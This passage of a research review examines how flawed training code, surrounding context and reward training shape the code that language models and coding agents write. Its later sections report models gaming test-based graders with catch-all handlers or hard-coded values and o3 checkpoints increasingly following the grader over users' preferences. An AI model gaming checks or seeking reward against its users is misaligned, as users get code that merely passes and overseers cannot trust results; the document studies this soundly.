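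The models' code had more smells than the human code, but in much the same proportions. Across nine types of smell in the details of the code, the correlation between human and model counts was at least 0.996 for every model, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Poor layout, mainly indentation, accounted for most of the violations and so dominates that figure, but without it the correlation for the models' average is still about 0.99. The nine types also rank in the same order of frequency for people and models. Across programming topics, the correlation was weaker, between 0.67 and 0.77.

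The biggest relative increases were in smells that people rarely produce. Naming problems rose from 4 to about 44 per 1,000 solutions. Signs of unfinished code, such as a missing default case or an empty error handler, rose from 3 to about 13, but dead code fell by about a quarter.

These correlations are weaker evidence for copying than they look, because Paul and colleagues did not examine any training data. People and models solved the same tasks, and some tasks need longer or more complicated code whoever writes it. An analyser with a strict indentation rule will also find many violations in almost any code. Both effects would make human and model counts rise and fall together even if the models had learned nothing from flawed examples.

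Paul and colleagues summarise two other studies that give more direct evidence of where the habit comes from. Siddiq and colleagues (2022) trained small models on three known datasets and found that the most frequent smells in the data were also the most frequent in the output, but did not test this relationship statistically. Feischl and Kern had models translate programs from one language to another. The translations had smells that seemed typical of what the model had learned about the target language, rather than the smells of the original program. This suggests that the training data had more influence than the prompt.

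### Rewriting flawed functions

Xue and colleagues rewrote flawed functions instead of deleting them, which would also have removed whatever was good about them. They used the Python part of CodeSearchNet, which contains about 450,000 functions with descriptions. SonarQube, another static analyser, found 203,180 smells of ten types. A tool that the team built around the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 then went through the smells one at a time, with instructions and examples for each type, and removed 91.6%.

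The team ran the tests of 50 projects before and after the rewrites to check whether the code still worked. About 91% of the rewrites kept the original behaviour, as far as the tests could detect. Functions with too many parameters were the hardest to fix. The tool removed only 61% of those smells, and 72% of its attempts preserved the behaviour.

The team then fine-tuned three models on the original data and, separately, on the rewritten data. Each model wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions, and SonarQube counted the smells. In another test, each model filled in one missing line in each of 1,000 functions, and the score was the share of completed functions that passed their tests.

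| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | Smells after original data | Smells after rewritten data | Correct lines before fine-tuning | Correct lines after original data | Correct lines after rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 | 73.0% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 | 81.6% | 78.7% | 88.3% |

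All three models wrote more code smells after training on the original data and far fewer after training on the rewritten data. Unlike deletion in the Semgrep experiment, rewriting also improved correctness. These results strongly support the view that flawed code is the cause.

But most of these smells are not shortcuts. Naming problems alone account for about two thirds of the fall in smells across the three models. In one rewrite that Xue and colleagues present as a success, the tool renamed a function from `Eq` to `equality` because SonarQube requires names to start with a lower-case letter or an underscore. The change may make the code easier to read, but calling a function `Eq` doesn't save the programmer any work, and whether the name is safe doesn't depend on the program's situation. None of the ten smell types covers missing input checks or fixed sleeps.

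The improvement in correctness may have come partly from training on code written by a capable language model, and not only from removing the smells. The experiment could not separate the two effects because it did not also train models on equally fluent rewrites that kept the smells.

### What data filters remove

Many researchers already filter their training data. *A Catalog of Data Smells for Coding Tasks* (Vitale, Oliveto and Scalabrino, 2025) reviews 107 papers and lists 71 kinds of problem in training data, along with the filters researchers use against them. Six of the papers dealt with self-admitted technical debt (SATD). The usual method is to search for words such as TODO and FIXME and delete the examples that contain them.

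The catalogue doesn't show that this improves a model. It is a literature review with no removal experiment of its own, and its discussion of SATD gives no measured effect. Vitale and colleagues do cite experimental evidence that some other problems cause harm, including dead code, vulnerable code and poorly chosen names. But they write that the effectiveness of filters in general is "mostly based on conjectures". They add that the accuracy of most detection methods is unknown, and that deleting examples can lose valuable or even unique ones.

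A keyword filter for SATD would catch the import script only because the author wrote TODO beside the sleep. If the author had deleted the comment and left the sleep, the function would pass. Such a filter therefore misses the shortcuts that programmers don't mention. It also removes "on-hold" comments, which are among the few that state when a shortcut should end.

Another filter in the catalogue deletes examples because the data lacks the context to explain them. Suppose two projects copy the same snippet from Stack Overflow, and it is both buggy and hard to read. One project fixes the bug and the other makes the code clearer. A dataset of code changes now has the same input with two different outputs. The usual remedy is to measure how much each project changed and discard the example with the larger change. Vitale and colleagues describe such pairs as conflicting, but each change may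 have been right for its project, and the data doesn't record what distinguished the two situations.

Another part of the catalogue comes close to the idea that missing reasons cause bad habits. If a training example shows a developer adding a check to a messy function and leaving the mess alone, a model may learn to make the same kind of change without knowing when it is appropriate. The developer was not working on readability, but the example doesn't record that. Researchers usually address this problem by adding information, such as the commit message, instead of deleting the example. Vitale and colleagues include lack of context, but not poor code quality, among the five problems they advise everyone to fix, whatever the task.

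Researchers also filter for code quality less often in pretraining, where models see the most code, than in fine-tuning. In the papers that Vitale and colleagues reviewed, they did so in 7 of 36 cases of pretraining and 30 of 97 cases of fine-tuning. The deletion and rewriting experiments also used fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether removing flawed code from a whole pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

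A broader review, *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), narrowed 2,298 search results to 114 papers on the quality of training data and of generated code. It concludes that few studies change one property of a dataset while holding everything else constant. Many models' developers have not disclosed their training data, so nobody can trace a flaw back to its source.

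He and colleagues group the reported links between training data and model output into 12 families. A link can count even if a paper only discusses it, so the number of papers behind each family shows how much attention it has received, not how strong the effect is. Their definition of a training-data problem mentions incorrect, outdated and unmaintainable code, noisy text, duplication and imbalance between programming languages, but not missing reasons. They do treat missing comments as a fault in generated code, because readers then have to work out the rationale themselves.

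### When the pattern is the same but the situation differs

A static analyser usually has no access to the facts that would excuse a pattern, as with the nested loop in the import script. What counts as a flaw also depends on the analyser. Siddiq and colleagues used Pylint and found smells in 39% to 97% of the functions in their datasets, compared with the 5% that Semgrep flagged. Improta and colleagues attribute the difference largely to warnings about indentation and long lines, which they had avoided by reformatting all their code first.

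One of their examples shows the difficulty. The task was to create a hashed column from the ID of a vehicle listing (a hash function turns any input into a short code of fixed length). The full-data model used MD5, and the cleaned-data model used the newer SHA-256. Semgrep flagged the MD5 version because attackers can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash, which makes MD5 unsuitable for digital signatures. But a label for a car advert may not need to resist attackers. If the column already contains MD5 hashes, the SHA-256 version will cause trouble even though it passes the analyser, because new entries won't match the old ones.

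Improta and colleagues checked Semgrep's accuracy by hand. Two of them inspected 400 flags, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 97.75% correct. In a study by Li and colleagues, which Paul and colleagues summarise, two reviewers both confirmed only 62.7% of the sampled issues, and 11% were false alarms. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show whether the flagged code was justified, since a reviewer can confirm that a function uses MD5 without knowing what the hash is for.

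Supporters of removal can reply that it works anyway. The model trained on cleaned data wrote far fewer flagged functions and solved about as many problems, so losing whatever good shortcuts were deleted does not seem to have hurt it. This reply is convincing for many patterns, because the safer version has almost no drawbacks. The most common best-practice flag in the Semgrep experiment was for opening a file without naming its text encoding. Naming it takes a few extra characters and rarely does any harm, so a model loses little by always doing it, whatever reasons programmers had for leaving it out.

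The reply is weaker when the safer version has a real drawback, as with repeated validation or a more complicated algorithm. In the earlier validation example, 34 of 100 similar functions skip validation, and 27 of those skips are justified. If a filter deleted all 34, a model trained on the rest would always validate. The number of public functions left without checks would fall from about 24 to zero, a large gain in safety. But the model would also validate input in the 27 functions that don't need it, and an analyser that only looks for missing checks would record only the improvement.

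The analyser's count would fall in the same way if all 34 programmers had been careless. Deleting flagged code makes a shortcut less common, so the view that models learn an average habit also predicts that deletion will reduce flaws. The experiments therefore support removal as a remedy but don't show that reasons are irrelevant. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to check whether the remaining shortcuts are in the right places. Neither experiment did this, and each measured its success with the same analyser used to choose what to remove.

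Sometimes the code itself contains information the analyser lacks. SonarQube flagged a function in CodeSearchNet for using both `return` and `yield`, which could cause a syntax error before Python 3.3. The function also used `yield from`, which requires Python 3.3 or later, so the warning did not apply. Xue and colleagues report that the language model in their cleaning tool inferred the version from `yield from` and left the function unchanged.

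## The view that models can read the situation from the surrounding code

The cleaning tool worked out the Python version from `yield from`, without a comment. According to the view that models can read the situation from the surrounding code, most shortcuts come with similar clues, so leaving out the reason does little harm because a good model can infer most of it.

Suppose the shop had published its whole repository instead of only the import script. The file might be named `nightly_import.py`, and a scheduler's settings might start it once a night, so a two-second wait would clearly be harmless. The next folder might contain the gateway's checks. A test might expect the 51st item in a price list to cause an error, which would reveal the 50-item cap even though the contract isn't in the repository. The code that calls a function can be just as informative. The refund function that Mahmud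 and colleagues described gets its database connection from its caller, so anyone who read the caller could find out whether a second run is safe.

Several clues together also help more than one. In the earlier validation example, one imperfect clue cut the number of public functions left unchecked from about 24 to 14. A second independent clue of the same quality lowers this to about 11, and a third to about 9, close to the 7 that the programmers themselves left unchecked. Real clues are rarely independent, because the person who names a file often names its folder too. Still, the calculation shows why someone might expect a whole repository to make up for most missing comments.

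*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) offers some support for this view. It covers code completion in Pharo, a programming language with little public code. Adding the most recently modified methods to the prompt raised the similarity between the models' completions and the original code by 14.54% on one measure and 20.21% on another. So models do use nearby code, though higher similarity doesn't show whether they understood the situation or picked up the local style.

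### Completing code near an admitted shortcut

A SATD comment is one of the more explicit clues in a file. Witte's bachelor's thesis, *Analyzing the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on the Code Completion Performance* (2025), tested how much such comments matter, using three small models with 135 million, 3 billion and 4 billion parameters and Java files from outside their training data. Each model saw the code above a method (a function that belongs to a class) and had to write the method. Witte compared the first, second and last methods after a SATD comment with random methods from files that had no SATD.

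The models did worst immediately after a SATD comment and better further away. The comment could have done harm, but Witte gives two other explanations. The methods further away tended to be shorter, and the models had more code to go on by the time they reached them. In a sample that Witte checked by hand, the methods that the models got right averaged 126 characters and the ones they got wrong averaged 581.

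In a cleaner comparison, Witte took files with several SATD comments and requested the same method twice, once with the comments and once without. Keeping the comments gave slightly better scores, but many outputs were nearly identical. Witte concludes that SATD in the input has a negligible effect, and that the method's length and complexity and the amount of context matter more.

One would expect this if the rest of the file already conveys the situation, but also if the comments had nothing to do with the methods. Witte inspected 40 files with SATD, and only six had the comment directly above the method in question. Only two of those six comments described a problem the method could fix, and the model failed both times.

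Witte also discarded the results from half of the design because a bug put the answer into many of the prompts. In those runs, the models were supposed to see the code below the gap as well as above it. Those results would have been more interesting here than the other half, because the code below a method may include its callers.

Another limitation of the scores is that they measure similarity to the original code. If the original method contained a misplaced shortcut, a model would score higher by reproducing it than by fixing it. Witte found a few original methods that were clearly broken or incomplete, and the models wrote similarly flawed code in their place.

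### Old bugs in new completions

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied that pattern on a larger scale in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects, and gave seven models the code above each faulty line. They compared the next line each model wrote with both the buggy line and the line that fixed it.

| Model | Wrote exactly the fixed line | Wrote exactly the old buggy line | Exact copies as a share of the model's buggy lines |
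|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 10.4% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 5.7% | 4.9% | 23.5% |
| CodeGen 350M | 5.5% | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 6.2% | 3.3% | 15.0% |

The last column counts a line as buggy if it was closer to the old bug than to the fix. Guo and colleagues report an average of 44.44% for the column, but its seven figures average about 37%.

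These models were not copying the bug from the prompt, which stopped just before it. Guo and colleagues attribute the bugs to memorised training data, which would contain both the buggy and the fixed versions of popular projects. Their second dataset, of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that the models were less likely to have seen, fits that explanation. GPT-4o wrote the exact old bug in only 6.2% of those tasks and the exact fix in 11.2%. *Model See, Model Do?* adds that exposure to a bug in training strongly increased a model's chance of writing it, while exposure to the fix helped only weakly.

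The surrounding code sometimes contained a good clue that models missed, which is awkward for this view. In one task the code should have set `iterator2` from an object called `p2`. The original programmer had used `p1` by mistake, and GPT-3.5 did the same, despite the 2 in the variable's name. The tasks were bound to be hard, though, since a programmer who could see the same code had already got each one wrong. GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 29.9% of comparable tasks without a history of bugs, more than twice its rate on the bug-prone ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, did no better on the bug-prone tasks, writing the exact fix in 13.9% of them and the exact bug in 11.9%. These results show that memory of the corpus can outweigh a clue in the surrounding code, but not how often that happens with shortcuts, because the mistakes tested would be wrong anywhere.

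In an older experiment, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the flaw in the prompt. For *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, they took correct solutions to short Python problems, reversed one operator (changing a plus to a minus, for instance) and cut the solution off a little later. CodeGen-2B-mono, a 2022 model, passed 54.9% of the time when it continued the correct beginning and 3.1% when it continued the altered one. With no beginning, it passed 9.3% of the time, more often than with the altered one.

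Some of that collapse came from the test's design, because the team kept only alterations that made the original solution fail, and the model could not edit the beginning. The more informative result is that in 90% of instances the model didn't react to the altered operator and wrote the sort of continuation that would have suited the correct version. It failed to account for what the code above now did. This wasn't copying, since the model repeated nothing from the flawed line.

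### Telling reading from copying

Suppose three functions in a file skip validation, and a model skips it in the fourth. The model may have inferred that the whole file sits behind a gateway, or it may equally have copied the pattern without considering where the input comes from. Either process produces the same code here, and that code is usually right because functions in one file tend to share a situation. The results differ only when the neighbouring code is a bad guide to the situation.

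A researcher can arrange this by placing identical code in a prototype and a production service, then separately changing what the neighbouring functions do. The table lists predictions for a model that relies only on the situation and for one that relies only on the neighbouring functions.

| Where the code sits | What the neighbouring functions do | Prediction if the model reads the situation | Prediction if the model copies |
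|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Skip validation | Skips | Skips |
| Prototype | Validate | Skips | Validates |
| Production service | Skip validation | Validates | Skips |
| Production service | Validate | Validates | Validates |

Only the two middle rows distinguish a model that reads the situation from one that copies the surrounding code, and those cases are probably rarer in real repositories. A test on ordinary files will therefore make a model that copies look as if it reads the situation.

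The closest published experiment tests when models leave functions as stubs. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang and colleagues also gave open models a function's first line and description under various one-line or two-line file headers, with no other code to copy. The median model left the function unwritten in 61.8% of tasks under headers that suggested a student exercise, compared with 18.2% under headers that suggested finished code, one of which labelled the file a "Production module". Models can evidently infer something about a file's purpose from its name alone, since replacing a word like "solution" with "starter" in the path of a course file raised the share of unwritten functions by 16.6 percentage points at the median. The effect was significant in all 23 models that the team could compare.

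Models also copy the surrounding code. When the team put a single stub above the task, the models nearly always left the new function as a stub of the same form. They wrote `pass` after a neighbour that contained only `pass`, and raised a "not implemented" error after one that raised the same error. For each form, the median model matched the neighbouring stub in 93% to 98% of tasks and almost never used a different kind. If the models had merely concluded that the file was an exercise, some of them should have used their usual placeholder, "# Your code here".

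Copying a neighbouring stub is a reasonable guess in real code. In the GitHub sample that Zhang and colleagues used, 12.6% of documented functions were stubs when the same file contained another stub, against 0.4% when it didn't. But copying doesn't take into account why the neighbour is a stub. The 7.1% error rate reported earlier applied when a stub appeared above, in the model's input. When the file's stub was further down, outside the model's input, the rate was 0.9%. Both groups of files mixed finished and unfinished functions, so the visible stub probably contributed more to the errors than the kind of file did.

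The two habits seem to depend on different parts of the network. In three small models, the team switched off attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, in one half of the layers at a time. The header's effect depended mostly on the first half of the layers, and the neighbour's mostly on the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested headers and neighbours each without the other, so their results don't fill in the middle rows of the table. A stub is also an easy case, because a file name that contains "starter" makes it almost explicit that the functions are unfinished. To decide whether a nested loop is acceptable, a model has to guess the length of a list from "production service". In *The Invisible Lottery*, models used the risky `eval` function far more often when the prompt mentioned a prototype, but the user had stated the situation outright.

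### Code that was right somewhere else

When a programmer brings code from one project into another, a model has to choose between copying it as is and adapting it to the surrounding code. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding in a Bubble?*, gave four models a piece of code, a description of what it should do and the class it had to fit into. The code was plausible by itself but wrong for that class. In their opening example, a function combines two status values by adding them. This works for ordinary numbers, but the class stores its statuses as bit flags, where each bit records a separate setting. Adding gives the right answer for 1 and 2, but for 1 and 1 it gives 2 instead of 1.

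The team built 3,683 such cases in Python. Kimi-K2, the best of the four models, passed the tests in 55.9% of them. When the team replaced the unsuitable code with a blank, pass rates on the cases that each model had helped to create rose from 53–56% to 69–72%. The class was the same both times, so in many of the failures the model could have found the right answer there but went wrong because plausible code was already in place.

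The blank also showed the models where to make a change, which may account for part of the gain. To check this, the team planted ordinary bugs, which would be wrong in any setting, in the same places, and the models corrected more of those than of the mismatches. In one case, a class for the card game Twenty-Four needed four random numbers. The models repaired code that drew three numbers and then checked that there were five, but left alone code that drew five and checked for five. The second version is internally consistent and wrong only for this game, which is also true of a shortcut used outside its original setting.

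Zhang, Mao and colleagues examined 1,250 failures by hand. In nearly 60% of them, the model had reproduced the unsuitable code unchanged, and the four models gave that code an average probability of 0.983 per token. In 50 cases they asked for an explanation along with the code, and 49 of the answers showed no sign that the model had noticed a mismatch.

This is the best evidence against the view, but the experiment withheld much of the context that the view assumes models can use. The team removed the callers and replaced meaningful names with neutral ones, so that models couldn't recall the original programs. It also used the models to write the unsuitable code, which favours mistakes that models are likely to accept, and each model did worst on the code it had written. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In an ordinary repository, with names and callers intact,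 failures should be less common than in this experiment.

Commercial tools have shown a similar weakness. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor with defective code that had been commented out. It reports that this code led the assistants to produce more defective code, up to 58.17%, even though a person would often take the comment marks as a sign that the code had been abandoned. An explicit instruction to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by no more than 21.84%. The assistants often completed a partial defect instead of repeating it word for word, so a test for exact copies would miss some of the influence.

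*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) applied half of the design in the table to agents. It asked an agent to add the same feature to versions of a repository that differed only in whether the related existing code was secure, then compared how often the new code was secure. It concluded that agents propagate existing vulnerabilities. Maintainers usually want new code to match the old, so an agent that follows insecure code is not necessarily careless, but an existing vulnerability does not justify adding another. The other half of the design would keep the code fixed and change only whether the repository is a prototype or a live service. No published study appears to have done that with skipped validation, slow loops or fixed sleeps.

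### Whether agents look before they simplify

A coding agent can look beyond the text in its prompt. If asked to tidy up the import script, it could find out what calls the script, run the tests, look up bug 812 and read the commit that added the sleep. If agents routinely did this, they would uncover much of the hidden context in a repository.

There doesn't seem to be a study of how often agents consult callers, issues or version history before they remove or simplify code, so the existing evidence is indirect. A simple test would be to ask an agent to clean up a function with an odd line that makes sense only in light of a caller or an old issue, and record whether the agent opened that caller or issue before deleting the line.

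*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied outdated notes written for agents. In 133 runs, agents followed a file path that was no longer correct, and in 130 of those they found the current location, mostly by searching the repository. But an agent can soon tell that a path is wrong. If it deletes a sleep that looks pointless, it gets no error, at least until the supplier's API next reports "ready" too early, so nothing prompts it to search.

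Agents do some of their checking because of their instructions. The system prompt in *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) tells the editing agent to check nearby code, tests and call paths when the issue or the patch requires it. The agent still has to recognise when a check is necessary.

Other systems fetch the history automatically. *HAFixAgent* (2025) describes a bug-fixing agent whose software runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, and adds one of three things from that commit to the prompt: the names of the functions in the files it changed, the function's code before and after, or the line-by-line changes to the file. All three show what changed, but none is the commit message, where a programmer would be most likely to have written why.

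An agent that searches the version history unprompted may be looking for the solution to its task rather than the reasons behind the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was working on a fix for WinForms, Microsoft's toolkit for desktop applications, and searched the history for a pull request connected to that fix. The paper lists this as a risk because a test repository's history can contain the solution.

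Benchmark designers respond by blocking access to a project's Git history. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for coding agents, forbids `git log`, `git show` and `git blame`, much as the KwaiKAT Team did in its training tasks. An agent trained under such rules gets no practice in using the history to find out why a line is there. If its grader only runs the tests, the agent also gets no credit for leaving a puzzling line alone unless a test depends on that line.

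## The view that reward training, more than the corpus, shapes what coding agents do

On this view, coding agents get most of their habits from reward training, and the shortcuts in the pretraining corpus are at most a starting point. Agents already write a good deal of public code, which researchers can examine.

### What agents leave in public repositories

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit carried an explicit trace of one of five AI tools, such as an agent's name in the author field. They ran static analysers on the changed files as they stood before and after each commit, and attributed a warning to a commit only if the warning was new and fell on a line the commit had changed.

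The study found 484,366 issues, 89.3% of them code smells. About 91% of the commits introduced no issues, and the other 9% introduced an average of 17.5 each. Of the issues the team could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%), so older issues don't seem more likely to have been removed. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, about 86% were real.

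The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches every kind of error. Claude Code wrote one in ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, that lasted only a few hours. It let a routine that loads a metadata file continue silently if anything went wrong, which is sensible only if the program can do without the metadata.

Another case involves a fixed sleep like the one in the import script. In Intel's librealsense, a library for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced the number of seconds with the constant `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`. The name shows what the program is waiting for, which many fixed sleeps leave unexplained. But Copilot never defined the constant, so the program crashed at that line, and three weeks passed before a maintainer set it to 3.

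Liu and colleagues did not analyse human commits in the same way, so none of this shows that agents write worse code than people. The agents' commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added, but added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

Developers' comments about AI code don't provide a comparison with human code either. For *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript code and found 6,540 different comments that mention AI tools. Developers also admitted technical debt in only 81 of them (1.2%). This is weak evidence about how often AI code is flawed, because the search finds a problem only if a developer noticed it, mentioned the AI and wrote a keyword such as TODO.

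In 34 of the 81 comments, the developer had doubts about the AI's code or had put off checking it. One kept a function that Copilot had suggested while admitting to having "no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Unlike a programmer who takes a shortcut and leaves no comment, this developer never knew the reason for the code.

Studies that compare models' code with people's have mixed results. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) uses the static analyser SonarQube to compare model and human solutions to Python problems. The models' code had fewer bugs overall and needed less effort to fix, but on competition-level problems it sometimes had structural faults that the human code lacked. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own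 programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times more verbose than code from 473 open-source repositories, but the repositories' code was written for different tasks.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a closer comparison, in which an agent will fix issues that developers resolved before 2021, starting from the code as it was before each fix. They have published their method and hypotheses but no results yet. They expect the agents to leave more technical debt than the developers did. The agents will get the issue and the code but not the project's history, which gives the developers an advantage because they may have known why a puzzling line was there. The study will also exclude metrics aimed mainly at security, reliability or performance, so it is unlikely to reveal much about skipped checks or slow loops.

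### Whether models check too little or too much

In their review of training data and generated code, He et al. report that generated code was at least as robust as the human version in 94.2% of annotated cases, meaning that it coped at least as well with bad input and unexpected failures. This counts against the common worry that model-written code leaves out checks.

The 94.2% figure comes from *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Five models each made ten attempts at each of 230 Python functions from real projects. The team kept only the solutions that passed the tests and a manual review, about 15% of the 11,500 attempts, so the comparison excluded any solution that failed a test because it lacked a check. The 94.2% also combines ties with wins, so it doesn't mean that the models usually did better than the programmers.

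*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used the Java half of the same benchmark and got a much worse result, with 43.1% of the models' code less robust than the human version. More than 90% of the shortfalls came from missing conditions, and 70% of those omissions were in the first line of the function, where programmers often check the input.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
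|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Java |
| Models | GPT-4 and four smaller code models without instruction tuning | Four small code models with instruction tuning |
| Code included | Solutions that passed the tests and a manual check | All solutions that compiled |
| Choice of each token | Random, weighted by probability | Always the most likely |
| Measure of robustness | Two people compared checks and error handling | A program compared the conditions in the code |
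| At least as robust as human code | 94.2% | About 57% |

How the models chose tokens may explain part of the difference. Where a condition was missing, `if` was among the models' three most likely next tokens in 69% of cases. As in the earlier validation example, a tool that always takes the most likely option omits a check that ranks second. So a model may omit a check even when its training has made that check quite likely.

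Neither Wang's team nor Li's assessed whether each check was needed. Wang's annotators credited validation and error handling wherever they appeared, and Li's measure counted extra conditions in the model's favour. A function behind the gateway that validated its input again would have scored as more robust than the programmer's version. Wang and colleagues note that programmers might omit checks by oversight or "to avoid excessive complexity", and avoiding complexity can be a good reason.

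The four smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested had no instruction tuning, so reward training can't explain the checks they wrote. The researchers suggest that these models learned to write checks from the training data. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, wrote the most robust and least concise code. That fits the view that reward training adds checks, but GPT-4 was also much larger than the other models.

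Little evidence supports the link to the training data. He and colleagues found only two papers, including Wang's, that connect error handling in training code with robustness. In the other, researchers removed empty error handlers and other problems from the training code, and the model then wrote tests that were better at finding bugs. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the handlers.

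Some evidence also suggests that error handling is becoming more common. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear, a vendor of code-analysis software, analyzed 623 million code changes and found 47% more "error masking" in 2026 than in its base year. GitClear's measure counts error handlers, stubbed methods and safe-navigation operators, which return an empty value instead of failing when an object is missing.

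This is a change over time across all commits, not a comparison of agents with people. About a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. If all commits carried equal weight and the other three quarters had not changed, the AI-assisted quarter would have to have nearly three times the original density of error masking to explain the whole rise. Changes in the kinds of projects or languages could account for some of the rise, and many of the handlers may be justified. Kadam treats GitClear's work as grey literature and does not use it as evidence for or against any technique.

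GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, blames models for favouring code that nobody will label as a defect. He warns that maintainers will eventually have to work out which error handling has a real cause and which an AI added for convenience. As with unexplained shortcuts, the reasons are missing, but this code looks careful.

The parser from the import script shows how such code can do harm. Suppose an agent tries to make it safer:

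```python
def parse(row):
    try:
        code, price = row.split(",")
        return {"code": code, "price": float(price)}
    except Exception:
        return {"code": "", "price": 0.0}
```

If the gateway lets a malformed row through, the original parser raises an error and the import stops before it saves anything. The new parser turns that row into an item with no code and a price of zero, which the shop then saves. Two malformed rows would stop the import, but with a misleading error about a duplicate item, because both would have the same blank code. The agent added error handling but no validation, so a negative price or a price of "nan" would still get through.

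In other places a catch-all handler is right. A server handling thousands of unrelated requests can use one to record an error and move on, so that one bad request doesn't bring down the rest. Error handling, like skipping a check, can therefore be misplaced, and a model that has only learned to use more of it will sometimes hide failures that somebody needed to see.

### What a test-based grader rewards

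Reward training could explain code like the new parser. If a test sends a malformed row and requires only that the function return something, the catch-all handler passes just as careful validation would, and it takes less work to write. Similarly, a function that hard-codes the one value a test expects can get the same reward as a function that calculates it.

Even a small advantage in pass rate can build up over training. Suppose a model adds a catch-all handler in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts pass 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training weights each kind of attempt by its pass rate, the odds of a handler rise by a fifth each round. After ten rounds, the model adds one in about 61% of attempts. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the example shows how reward training can move a habit far from its base rate in the corpus.

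In the validation example, this could change where a model places checks. Suppose the tests for the 70 public functions include a malformed row, and the tests for the 30 with trusted input don't. A model that skips validation 34% of the time fails the tests for about 24 of the public functions. Always validating would pass every test, so training pushes the model towards validating in all 100 functions, including the 27 where programmers had good reason not to.

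Better clues in the code wouldn't necessarily help. Even if every file made clear whether its input was safe, a model would earn the same score for always validating as for validating only where necessary, so the reward would give it no incentive to learn the difference. A grader could create that incentive by penalising needless checks, but it would first need a way to identify them.

Slow loops pass any test that uses a short list, so the reward leaves that habit roughly unchanged. Reward training with ordinary tests could therefore produce code with too many checks and the same slow loops. This loosely fits Kadam's own experiments, in which maintainability and security improved with general capability across thirteen current models, while efficiency did not. But more capable models differ in many ways besides their reward training.

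Tests that check only whether a program works also leave gaps in security. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks. On this view, agents add only the checks that their graders happened to test.

Replacing the tests with a static analyser, or combining the two, may only change what the model learns to exploit. Kadam's review found that optimising for a single automated measure of quality encourages models to game it, including with fixes that pass the analyser but don't satisfy human reviewers. In some studies, reinforcement learning led models to write trivial code.

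Kadam's experiments point to a similar problem even without further training. Kadam compared having a model revise its code in response to an analyser's warnings with generating several answers and keeping the best, using the same amount of computation. The revisions did better only on the analyser's own warning count, and another model acting as a judge rated the revised code lower. This is another reason for caution about the earlier experiments that deleted or rewrote flawed training code.

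Reward training may also make code longer. Kadam cites work showing that when models train on human feedback, much of the gain in reward comes from longer responses. Neither that study nor a related one on reinforcement learning looked at code quality, so the link between reward training and verbose code is a guess.

### Learning what the grader prefers

The argument so far holds even if a model only repeats whatever scored well. A model could also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader prefers and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking, which is a particular way of cheating. For example, a model might learn to skip difficult tests without tending in general to follow its grader.

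Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users whenever the grader and users favor the same behavior. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, therefore set the two preferences against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. Another copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the direction of the difference showed whose preference had more influence.

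The test used three pairs of coding styles: defensive error handling, where the code catches errors and returns a fallback value, against code that fails at once; single against double quotation marks; and two ways of building a list. Other versions of the test replaced either the grader or the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across all three styles and 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the models hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

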